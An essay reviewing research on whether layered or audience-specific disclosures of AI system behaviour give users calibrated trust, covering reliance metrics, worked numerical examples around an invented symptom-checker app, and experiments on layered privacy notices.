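# Do Tiered Disclosures of AI Behaviour Produce Calibrated User Trust?

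## What tiered disclosure is and what it is meant to achieve

A tiered disclosure is a description of an AI system that its maker issues at several levels of detail, or in several versions for different readers. It covers what the system can do, how often it goes wrong, which people it serves badly and what data went into it. A company might put one sentence on the screen, with links to a page of explanation and a long report. Or it might write one account for customers and another for regulators. Public bodies do this too. The British government's register of the algorithms it uses has a short tier for general readers and a detailed one for specialists.

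Supporters of tiered disclosure hope it will give users calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how well the system performs. Sceptics expect users to click past the disclosures, as they do with terms of service. Few researchers have tested this directly, so much of the evidence comes from related fields, especially research on privacy notices and medical consent forms.

An invented case will make the terms easier to hold on to. Suppose a company sells a symptom checker, a phone app into which people type their symptoms. The app answers with one of three recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor this week, or go to hospital now. The company has tried it on cases for which doctors know the right answer, and the app was right in 90% of them. One test case in six concerned a child under five. With those children the app was right 70% of the time, and with everybody else 94%. The company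 describes all this at three depths:

- On the opening screen stands one line: "This app uses AI and can make mistakes. It does not replace a doctor."
- One tap away is a one-page summary, with the 90% and the 70% on it.
- Behind a further link is a technical report of eighty pages, which lists every error by age, sex and complaint. A patient reader will find there that most of the errors with small children were of one kind: the app recommended staying at home when the child needed a hospital.

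All three texts are entirely true, but readers would have quite different ideas of when to believe the app depending on whether they stopped at the first, second or third.

### Layers and versions

The symptom checker's three texts are layers of a single disclosure. Everyone sees the first, and readers must open the deeper ones. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guidebook chapter for people who design AI products, recommends "partial explanations", which leave out whatever is unknown, very complex or of no use to the reader. It also recommends putting more detail underneath for curious readers.

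The company could instead write audience-specific versions: a leaflet for parents, a sheet for family doctors, and a file for the medical regulator. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) sort the audiences that other researchers have named into five groups: developers and researchers, owners and managers, regulators, experts in the field such as doctors or bankers, and end users together with society at large. They point out that an explanation that satisfies a developer may be a poor one for a patient.

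A disclosure can combine the two forms. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose a design that gives engineers, decision-makers and the public separate accounts. Each account draws on the same record of claims and tests, marks its simplifications and links back to the evidence, so a reader of the public account could still examine the evidence behind it.

Where the forms of tiered disclosure don't overlap, they differ in who can catch a bad summary. A suspicious parent can open the eighty-page report, but may never learn that a regulator's file exists and may have no right to see it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) discusses disclosures that go only to auditors, to an expert agency or to a court under a protective order. The public then depends on those intermediaries, who have interests of their own (an auditor's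 may depend on who pays, for example). The paper also describes phased disclosure, in which a developer must release finer detail if the earlier material raises red flags, largely regardless of whether individual readers are curious.

### Comprehension, trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Writers on AI often use these words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about disclosure comes from running them together.

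Comprehension is whether a reader can correctly answer questions about what the company disclosed. For example, someone who has understood the summary page can say that the app does worse with small children. Zhu and colleagues warn that neither confidence nor a sense of clarity is enough to demonstrate understanding.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. This is the usual definition, and it comes from research on autopilots and industrial control rooms. Reliance is what a person then does, such as accepting or rejecting a piece of advice. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person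 may also have to rely on a system they trust little. A parent who lives two hours from the nearest doctor is in roughly that position.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people can trust a system that lacks it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as trustworthy in some respect if it is capable of doing what people count on it to do in that respect. The paper uses an attractive interface as an example. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together, but a user who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if somebody secretly made the model worse. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, even when the model is good.

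Raising trust is therefore the wrong goal for a disclosure. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not question a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. More trust would have helped at the mill, but on the ship it would have made no difference or made things worse. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". By the same reasoning, a disclosure about a bad system succeeds when it lowers trust, so a company is wrong to measure a disclosure's success by how much customers trust the product after reading it.

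The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Avoiding both requires discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones, which a correct general opinion of the system does not provide. Suppose a father consults a health app about his two-year-old's fever, knowing that the app is right 90% of the time. That is system-level information, and it gives him no reason to treat tonight's answer differently from any other. Case-level information would be a signal about this particular answer, such as a low-confidence warning. The app's accuracy figure for small children lies somewhere in between, since it describes the system but he can apply it to his own case.

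Another example from Jacovi and colleagues shows how useful such a pattern can be. They imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern and a user learns that pattern, the user can sensibly trust the model on some cases and ignore it on others, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to AI tools for lawyers. It argues that a lawyer should check a tool in proportion to its weakness at the task, then decide whether to accept or override each output.

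All of this assumes that advice is right or wrong and that someone can find out which. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think researchers apply this assumption too widely. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which of two paths to take, and the tool correctly recommends the shorter one. The path has no shelter, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips and injures their head. It seems unhelpful to ask whether the hiker should have trusted the tool, because the length of the path was not the main thing at stake. Benk and Sokol would still use calibrated trust for well-defined problems. The symptom checker mostly fits that description, since doctors can usually establish afterwards whether the child needed a hospital, but a chatbot that advises someone on leaving a marriage does not.

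### From notice to decision

A disclosure can calibrate trust only if its reader completes a series of steps. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) sets out such a series for computer security warnings. People must notice the warning, keep their attention on it long enough, understand it, know what to do about it, remember that, and recognise the situation in which it applies. A tiered disclosure about an AI system adds two more steps, opening a deeper layer and forming a belief about reliability, since trust rests on such beliefs. Knowing what to do, remembering it and recognising the situation are all parts of applying what one has read, so they can be counted as one step, which makes six in total. The father can fail at each of them.

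1. He has to notice that there is a disclosure. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to secure websites never looked for the lock icon in their browser, and people stop seeing what they see every day.
2. He has to open the summary. The line on the first screen gives him little reason to, and the child is crying.
3. He has to read it, at least as far as the 70%.
4. He has to understand it. He might take the 70% for the share of small children whom the app can assess at all.
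5. He has to turn it into a belief about how reliable the app is. Plenty of people would understand the figure perfectly well and conclude that the company's lawyers wanted it there.
6. He has to apply the belief to the answer in front of him. If he read the summary in March and the fever comes in June, he must remember the figure and see that this is the kind of case it was about.

Losses add up quickly along such a chain. At a hypothetical rate of 80% of the remaining readers completing each step, about 26% would reach the end. At 90%, about 53% would. Cranor warns that people skip or repeat steps, so the sequence is more a checklist than a model of how people think. Skipping steps can also be an advantage. Google PAIR's guidebook has a mock-up of a running app that shows, alongside an evening route, a warning that its recommendations do not include street-light data, so the runner doesn't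 have to open or remember anything. The guidebook advises against the warning "Be careful on your evening run", which is hard to act on.

In a ritual disclosure, a company produces the text and users acknowledge it, but neither what users know nor what they decide changes. Acknowledgement is not a link in the chain, so the father can tick a box marked "I understand" without completing any of the links. *Update Opacity* (2026), on AI systems that change after people have started to use them, makes a reasonable case for keeping records showing that users received and acknowledged notice of a change. A hospital may need such records to settle who was responsible for what. But they are only evidence of delivery, and an organisation that only counts acknowledgements cannot tell a ritual disclosure from one that works.

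Ritual disclosure may also do harm. A contributor to The Regulatory Review, replying to two critics of disclosure, argued that people want disclosures, perhaps most of all the ones they do not read, because these give them an illusion of knowledge. If so, a technical report could raise users' trust even if they never read it. But a disclosure that no user reads may still improve the product. Cofone and Strandburg would require developers to publish their error rates for different groups of people, partly because developers would then have to calculate them. Users would benefit from a better app, but their trust would be no better calibrated.

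### The case for tiering and the case against it

The argument for tiering is that readers have limited attention and need different things. Few users would read eighty pages on the opening screen. Participants in a study of AI labels on news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), said that people might ignore the longer labels, as they do cookie banners. An auditor, however, needs more than a single line. Cofone and Strandburg add that some material, such as computer code with the sensitive parts redacted, is harmless to publish but useless to most of the public, and that some developers have fair reasons to show an auditor what they would not show a competitor. Tiering is meant to give each group what it needs without making it read what the others need. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), which studies what happens when users cannot see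 how good an AI system is, also favours minimal disclosures and expandable panels over exhaustive disclosures.

Most of this is reasoning about design. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tried their proposal on two hypothetical cases and say these do not establish that it works.

The contributor was replying to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the harshest critics of disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they surveyed research on laws that require lenders, doctors and sellers to inform people, and concluded that such laws regularly fail. They argue that success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and readers. They also complain, there and in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), that disclosures put "complex facts in complex language". A defender of tiering can agree and reply that a short first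 layer solves this problem. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider also say that able policymakers have tried method after method for decades, and they would presumably regard tiering as one more.

Two objections apply to tiering in particular. One is that the first layer replaces the rest. If hardly anyone opens the second, then ordinary users get only a short notice, and they don't benefit from the later layers, however good those are. The other is that the discloser decides what goes in the first layer. Our company could move the 70% from the summary to page 41 of the report and leave the 90% where it is. Without the company hiding anything or lying, the father could complete all six links and still trust the app too much. Even the current summary doesn't serve him especially well, because the fact he most needs, that the app says "stay at home" when it is unsure about a two-year-old, appears only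 in the technical report.

The objections are more serious together, because a self-serving first layer matters most when people read no further. Low readership of the lower layers would matter little if somebody disinterested wrote the first, so critics of secrecy have tried to limit the discloser's freedom to choose what to report. *When Life Gives You AI* recommends standard templates so that developers cannot report selectively. Cofone and Strandburg want error rates by group to be a compulsory starting point, because a general description ("our system is designed to be fair") does not reveal whom the system fails. Neither remedy addresses how few people read past the first layer. How many do is an empirical question that arguments about design can't settle.

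### Why privacy notices and consent forms are useful comparisons

Companies have published short and layered privacy notices for years, and hospitals and drug trials have used similar consent forms. Researchers have tested both, often by giving one group the long version and another the short one. The readers resemble AI users in the ways that matter for the early links. They are laypeople, they did not come to read, and they know far less than the party that wrote the text.

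The comparison weakens once people start using the system. A privacy notice or a consent form informs a single decision, to agree or to decline, which a person usually makes with the text at hand. Someone who uses an AI system makes a new decision each time it answers, perhaps thousands of them, mostly long after closing the disclosure, and the system may have changed in the meantime. Users also learn from repeated experience, which a patient consenting to an operation seldom can. Lee and See report that operators' trust falls after they see a machine fail and that first experiences have a lasting effect, so users will weigh whatever they once read about an AI system against a growing body of personal evidence.

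Medical consent and reliance on AI also differ in what counts as success. A patient's consent is judged by whether it is informed, not whether it is right, so medical researchers have good reason to stop at comprehension. Relying on an AI system's advice can be a mistake, and trials of notices and consent forms can provide very little evidence on whether people would reject that advice when it is wrong, though they can provide good evidence on whether people open, read and understand a layered text.

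## How calibrated trust is measured, and which disclosures could change it

To show that a disclosure calibrated users' trust, a researcher must compare what users think or do with how well the system performs. There are several ways to do this, and the same disclosure can appear to work by one measure but not by another.

### Ratings and estimates

The easiest method is a questionnaire. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had participants rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Such ratings can show whether a disclosure raised or lowered trust, but not whether it brought trust to the right level, because nobody knows what score out of seven suits a system that is right 80% of the time.

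Asking for a number gets round this. If users estimate how many of the system's next 100 answers will be right, the researcher can subtract:

*calibration gap = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy*

A positive gap means too much trust. Positive and negative gaps can cancel out when averaged, so it is safer to average their absolute values. For example, if half the users of a system that is 80% accurate guess 100% and the other half guess 60%, the average gap is zero even though every user is off by 20 points.

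"Actual accuracy" can also mean two things. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people an AI's verdicts on 15 pictures of skin lesions each. They compared people's judgments both with the system's overall accuracy and with its accuracy on the 15 cases that the person had seen. The two can differ a good deal in so small a sample, and a user who goes by experience may then look miscalibrated against the published figure. (Their participants also hardly separated trust from estimated accuracy when rating single cases.)

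Ratings and estimates don't record what people do with the advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. A disclosure could change people's questionnaire answers without changing most of their behaviour.

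### Counting decisions

Behavioural measures start from two facts about each decision: whether the advice was right, and whether the user took it.

*over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice*

*under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice*

Either rate is useless alone. Someone who rejects everything has an over-reliance rate of zero.

Even together they have a flaw, which is that people often agree with the AI by coincidence. Suppose a mother has already decided to take her child to hospital when the symptom checker tells her to go. She goes, and a researcher who sees only the final decision records that she accepted the advice, though it changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a first decision, then show the advice, then ask for a final decision. Since each of the three can be right or wrong, there are eight combinations. Raees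 and Papangelis set them out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, with the names that different researchers give them:

| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Judged without the first decision | Judged by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
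| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

On a yes-or-no question, the four uncounted rows are those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves them out for the same reason: one cannot infer reliance from agreement. The other four rows give two measures:

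*relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user began wrong and the advice was right*

*relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer ÷ times the user began right and the advice was wrong*

A perfect user would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation scored about 30% on AI reliance and 72% on self-reliance. They therefore gave way to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they gave way to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues read the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but that seems too generous, because people were about equally reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong.

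Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together because they can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports one case in which example-based explanations raised the first and lowered the second. A researcher who reported only one measure could have called the explanations a success or a failure, depending on which one they chose.

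The measures are also limited because they require people to make an initial decision before seeing the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people outside the laboratory often don't do this, and that those who do may cling to their decision. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that making people commit themselves first reduces over-reliance. If so, the measurement itself reduces over-reliance, and users at home may accept more wrong advice than the laboratory figures suggest.

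### What the field measures, and on whom

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers, mostly from 2023 to 2025. They selected them from 729 search results because the researchers had measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Even these papers had no standard measure. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight under-reliance. Two classed each outcome by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental, so a user who dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one showed "beneficial over-reliance".

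Over-reliance is also calculated in different ways. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides by every case in which the user and the AI first disagreed, whereas Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, divide by every case in which the AI was wrong. Suppose a user initially disagrees with the AI 20 times and gives way to wrong advice in four of those cases. The AI is wrong ten times in all, and the user agrees with it from the start in the other six. Over-reliance is then 20% (4/20) by the first formula and 100% (10/10) by the second, so figures from different studies can't be compared without checking the denominator.

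In 20 of the 22 papers, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and the average number of participants was 309. Relying on lay participants is less of a drawback for research on public disclosure than it would be for a study of radiologists. The tasks are a bigger worry, because nearly half the papers set people tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis note that most of this research covers single sessions and questions with a fixed right answer, and that researchers have hardly begun to devise equivalent measures for generative AI. Almost none of the research covers people who read a disclosure and need to use it months later.

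### Why an accurate warning can make decisions worse

A hypothetical example shows what these measures can hide. An AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90% of its answers and reverses the rest, but can't tell which are wrong, so they accept 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. They therefore accept 72 right answers and reverse two wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions in all.

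The company now adds a notice: "This system is wrong one time in five." The user believes it and starts accepting only 80% of answers, but still doesn't know which ones to doubt. Trust now matches accuracy, but the user accepts 64 right answers and reverses four wrong ones. That makes 68 correct decisions, six fewer than before.

| How the user treats the advice | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
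|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of everything | 18 | 8 | 74 |
| Accepts 80% of everything, after the notice | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 95% of right and 40% of wrong advice | 8 | 4 | 88 |

Schoeffer and colleagues give the general formula. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and a user who can't tell right advice from wrong accepts a share *a* of it, then on yes-or-no questions

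*share of correct decisions = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)*

With *p* at 0.8, this comes to 0.2 + 0.6*a*. Accepting fewer answers lowers the total, so a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best by accepting everything and getting 80% right. With more than two possible answers, rejecting lowers the total further, because a user who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one.

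A company that measured only over-reliance would have called the notice a success, because that rate fell from 90% to 80%. It would have missed that under-reliance, which fewer researchers report, doubled. The user in the first row would also do better by accepting more advice, even though 18 of their 26 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like too much trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found this contradiction in published experiments. Teams that did worse than the AI alone appeared to rely on it too little, but most of their losses came from accepting its errors.

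Their solution is to split the user's loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the user's first decision and the AI's advice, and knows which is more likely to be right in each case. Suppose this ideal decision-maker would get 90 cases right, and the better of the user and the AI working alone would get 80, so combining them could add at most 10. Suppose also that the ideal decision-maker would get only 88 right if it had to side with the AI as often as the real user does when the user and the AI disagree. The two lost cases are reliance loss. If the real user gets 78 right, the ten cases between 78 and 88 are discrimination loss. As shares of the possible gain, the losses are 20% and 100%. A notice about the AI's average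 accuracy could recover at most the 20%.

Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas for the best and worst possible results lead to the same conclusion about the notice. A user who accepts 90 answers from our system must accept at least ten wrong ones, and so can get at most 90 decisions right. A user who accepts 80 could get all 100 right. The notice therefore raised the highest possible score from 90 to 100, while the user's actual score fell from 74 to 68.

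System-level information can therefore correct the average level of trust, but it cannot by itself help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The result in the last row of the table requires a case-level signal, one that differs between answers people should accept and answers they should doubt. I invented that row's figures too, and real signals may do much worse. A rise in the share of good decisions does not prove that such a signal is working. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, with no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. That can happen whenever an AI is right more often than not and people accept more of its advice.

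System-level information is still useful for deciding whether to consult the system at all. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think researchers should judge reliance by this kind of reasoning and not by how each case turns out. They imagine an AI giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, relying on the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows whoever is more likely to be right. By that standard, a user who would get 60 of our 100 questions right alone should accept all of the system's answers, and one who would get 95 right should ignore the system. The disclosure "wrong one time in five" gives both of them the information they need. But Fok and Weld also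 say that a policy based only on past performance can never beat the better of the two, person or AI.

Accuracy figures for particular groups can help users more than an overall figure. The symptom checker described earlier is right 70% of the time for children under five and 94% for everyone else, or 90% overall. If families can also ring a nurse who is right 85% of the time with patients of any age, those who know only the 90% figure have no reason to ring. Once they know the 70% figure, they can ring about children under five and use the app for everyone else. If all families did this, the share of right advice would rise from 90% to 92.5%. This works because the app's errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish such systematic errors from random ones, which no user can learn to spot.

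### How opening rates dilute effects

All of this assumes that the user has read the disclosure. In a tiered disclosure most of the useful material is in layers that users must open, so what a layer does for its readers and what it does for the public can be very different:

*average gain = share who open the layer × gain among those who open it*

If 5% of users open a summary page and their scores on a comprehension test rise by 20 points, the average gain across all users is one point. An experiment that shows the page to every participant will find a gain of about 20 points, which overstates the average gain a company will get from publishing the page behind a link.

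A rise of one percentage point is also very hard to detect. By the usual rule of thumb for planning trials, a researcher needs about 100 people in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who answer a question correctly, but about 40,000 to detect a rise from 50% to 51%. An experiment of the usual size in this field could easily find no effect from a disclosure layer that greatly helped the few people who read it.

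Comparing the people who opened the layer with those who didn't doesn't solve this, because people choose whether to open it, and those who do may be more careful, better educated or more worried to begin with. If they would have scored 70 without reading it, and the others 50, even a useless page would appear to add 20 points. If people open the page because they are confused, the comparison could instead understate its effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for example, participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less. The evidence may have made them wary, or they may have looked for it because they were already wary.

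The remedy is to offer the layer to a random half of users and compare everyone in that half, whether or not they opened it, with everyone in the other half. If the difference is one point and 5% opened the layer, dividing one by 0.05 gives the 20-point gain among openers, provided that seeing the link had no effect on those who didn't open it. This estimate applies only to people who choose to open the layer, and the other 95% might gain a different amount if they were made to read it.

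### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues have a theory of why people so often accept wrong advice without looking into it. Other researchers had blamed built-in biases of human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people choose, not always consciously, between engaging with a task and simply relying on the AI, and that they weigh the effort of each against what it brings. Put crudely, checking is worthwhile when

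*chance the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the mistake > effort of checking*

A system-level notice could help indirectly here. A father who learns that the app is wrong with small children 30% of the time, rather than 10%, has more reason to check its answers. Whether he then makes a better decision depends on whether there is anything he can check.

Five studies with 731 people tested the theory with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start, and a simulated AI recommended an exit with 80% accuracy. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw an explanation in the form of the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The results mostly fitted the theory. The drawn path made no measurable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced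 it in large mazes, which are tedious to solve alone. Over-reliance was higher when the path was written out as "left, up, right", which took more effort to follow, than when it was drawn. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

An obvious objection is that errors in these explanations were easy to see. Anyone who follows the drawn path can see it cross a wall, whereas an app that wrongly recommends staying at home may give reasons that look sensible. When the researchers coloured the path blue after the wall, over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw that version. The theory's predictions are also hard to test. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the drawn path to help in medium mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that those mazes might not have been hard enough. They may well be right, but unless somebody can say in advance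 how hard a maze must be, almost any failure can be explained this way.

A further difficulty with tiered disclosure is that someone deciding whether to open a second layer has to guess what is in it. In the maze, the explanation was already on the screen, so people could see roughly what checking would involve. The father would gladly spend a minute to learn about the 70%, but he doesn't know that figure exists, so he would choose badly even if the theory describes his choice correctly.

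Fok and Weld focus on a different part of the inequality, the chance that checking reveals the error. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. For example, a passage from a reliable encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm is enough to verify where he was born. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive does little to verify that label, because the reviewer may have praised the special effects but hated the film. Both explanations consist of highlighted text, so format doesn't determine whether an explanation helps. For a single decision, it also matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

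As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies and compare how well a person and an AI did together with how well each did alone. In the five tasks where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the team did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, it did not. In the last three it did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations into verifiable and unverifiable after the results were published. The maze study is also one of the five, so the two theories rest partly on the same evidence.

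Schemmer and colleagues' experiment is the best counterexample. Its explanations highlighted words in hotel reviews, which Fok and Weld class as an unverifiable kind of explanation. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell only from 72% to 69%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. People became more willing to take right advice without becoming much more willing to take wrong advice, so they seem to have become slightly better at telling the two apart. Fok and Weld could answer that the improvement was barely statistically significant, and that people with the AI's help still did not do significantly better than they did alone. I think the result counts against the broad claim that unverifiable explanations are useless, but not against the narrower claim about outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone.

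Fok and Weld allow some exceptions. An explanation can expose a mistake without proving the right answer, as when a program that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. If the symptom checker listed the facts behind its advice and gave the child's temperature as 37.9 when the father had meant to type 39.7, he would catch the error. But he could not use the list to verify that a child with a temperature of 39.7 is safe at home, because that depends on medical knowledge he lacks and on what happens overnight.

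By either theory, the deeper layers of most disclosures are poorly suited to users in the middle of a decision. They take effort to reach and read, and they rarely help anyone verify a particular answer because they describe the system as a whole. Auditors and regulators, however, have to decide whether anyone should use the symptom checker for small children at all, and the eighty pages of errors are the evidence they need to check.

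## Experiments on layered and shortened privacy notices

By 2005 several large companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Procter & Gamble, were publishing layered privacy notices. The law firm Hunton & Williams had popularised the format, in which each company writes its own one-screen summary under standard headings and links to its full policy. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, by McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, recounts that regulators also liked the idea. Richard Thomas, then Britain's Information Commissioner, called for layered policies after research in which nearly 75% of participants said they would read privacy policies if companies designed them better. The Article 29 Working Party, a committee of the EU's data-protection authorities, published instructions for writing them. Australia's Privacy Commissioner adopted a layered policy in 2006 as a model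 for other organisations.

In 2018, the Working Party's guidelines on transparency under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation still recommended layered notices for websites. Under the guidelines, the first layer should state who the company is, what it wants the data for, what rights the reader has, and whatever would affect or surprise the reader most. The regulation also requires a company to prove that people consented, but not that they understood, as Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*.

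### Readers who stop at the short layer

In late 2008 McDonald and colleagues tested what readers could find in a privacy policy, whereas Thomas had relied on people's predictions about their own reading. They showed 749 internet users one policy each and asked whether the site used cookies, whether it linked to a form for leaving its marketing list, whether it could pass on an email address to other marketers, and whether it could use a phone number for telemarketing. The possible answers to each of the four questions were "yes", "no" and "the policy does not say", so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

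The policies came from Disney, Microsoft, Nextag, IBM, Walmart and O'Reilly, with every company renamed "Acme". Each policy appeared in its original prose and as a Privacy Finder report, a list of standard statements that software generates from a machine-readable version of the policy. Microsoft and IBM also had layered versions, and the researchers wrote one for O'Reilly by following published instructions. This table averages the share of correct answers for those three companies:

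| Question | Original prose | Layered | Privacy Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 94% | 78% | 94% |
| Is there a link to an opt-out form? | 52% | 43% | 80% |
| May it share an email address? | 55% | 57% | 65% |
| May it use a phone number for telemarketing? | 36% | 28% | 68% |

Readers of layered policies answered faster than readers of ordinary prose, averaging 4.0 minutes rather than 5.4 on the opt-out question and 5.7 rather than 8.2 on the telemarketing question. But they also made more mistakes on three of the four questions. With about 160 readers per format, the gaps of eight or nine points on telemarketing and opt-outs could be due to chance, but the 16-point gap on cookies almost certainly isn't.

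McDonald and colleagues inferred from where the mistakes occurred that few people had gone past the short layer, but they didn't count clicks on the link to the full policy. IBM's short layer told readers they could turn off cookies in their browser but did not say outright that the site used them, and 69% answered correctly, compared with 86% of those who had the prose version. Microsoft's short layer had an opt-out link, but the link text, "Web form", didn't indicate what the form did, and only 18% answered correctly. O'Reilly's short layer included the full sentence about opting out, and 92% answered correctly, about as many as with the prose version. Layering therefore did not reduce correct answers when the answer was plainly visible in the first layer.

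Many readers who stopped early seem to have taken the short layer for the whole policy. Only 16% of those with Microsoft's layered policy answered the telemarketing question correctly, half the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers also counted "the policy does not say" as correct, the differences between formats were no longer significant. This suggests that many people reported a practice as unmentioned when the full policy, one click away, covered it. McDonald and colleagues write that a layered notice "effectively hides information and reduces transparency" unless the summary covers every topic readers care about. People also agreed more strongly that a layered policy was easier to understand than most, with a rating of 4.8 out of 7 against 4.4 for the other formats.

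The same mistake would be harmful with the symptom checker. A father who assumed that the app works as well for children as for adults, because the summary didn't mention children, would be worse off than one who knew that he hadn't read the details.

The participants may have had little reason to click, since their answers did not affect their chances in the lottery for gift certificates. But they had a specific question and a link to the document that answered it, while most visitors to a website have no question in mind.

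### Putting key facts where people will see them

A decade later, the Behavioural Insights Team tested a wider range of designs for the British government. *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six randomised experiments with 7,953 participants whose age, gender and region matched the population. These participants had a reason to find the answers, because the team told them that questions would follow and paid them about ten pence for each correct answer. In five of the experiments, the main outcome was a score out of eight.

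One experiment tested layering directly by having 1,867 participants look for pet insurance on an imaginary price comparison website. The control group saw a paragraph summarising the privacy policy, with a link to the full text. The layered version replaced the paragraph with seven headings, each of which revealed its text when clicked. Comprehension was 4.2% lower than in the control group, or about 0.14 of a question. That difference could easily be chance, but the result rules out a gain of more than about 0.1 of a question. On the four questions that the summary answered, scores were 8.2% lower, a weakly significant result. The team attributes this to people having to click seven times to read what everyone else could see without clicking.

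Two other designs did better in that experiment. Short explanations that popped up as people filled in each part of the form raised scores by 8.9%, and a summary in seven boxes with icons raised them by 6.8%. The pop-ups showed people each fact when it mattered, without their having to look for it.

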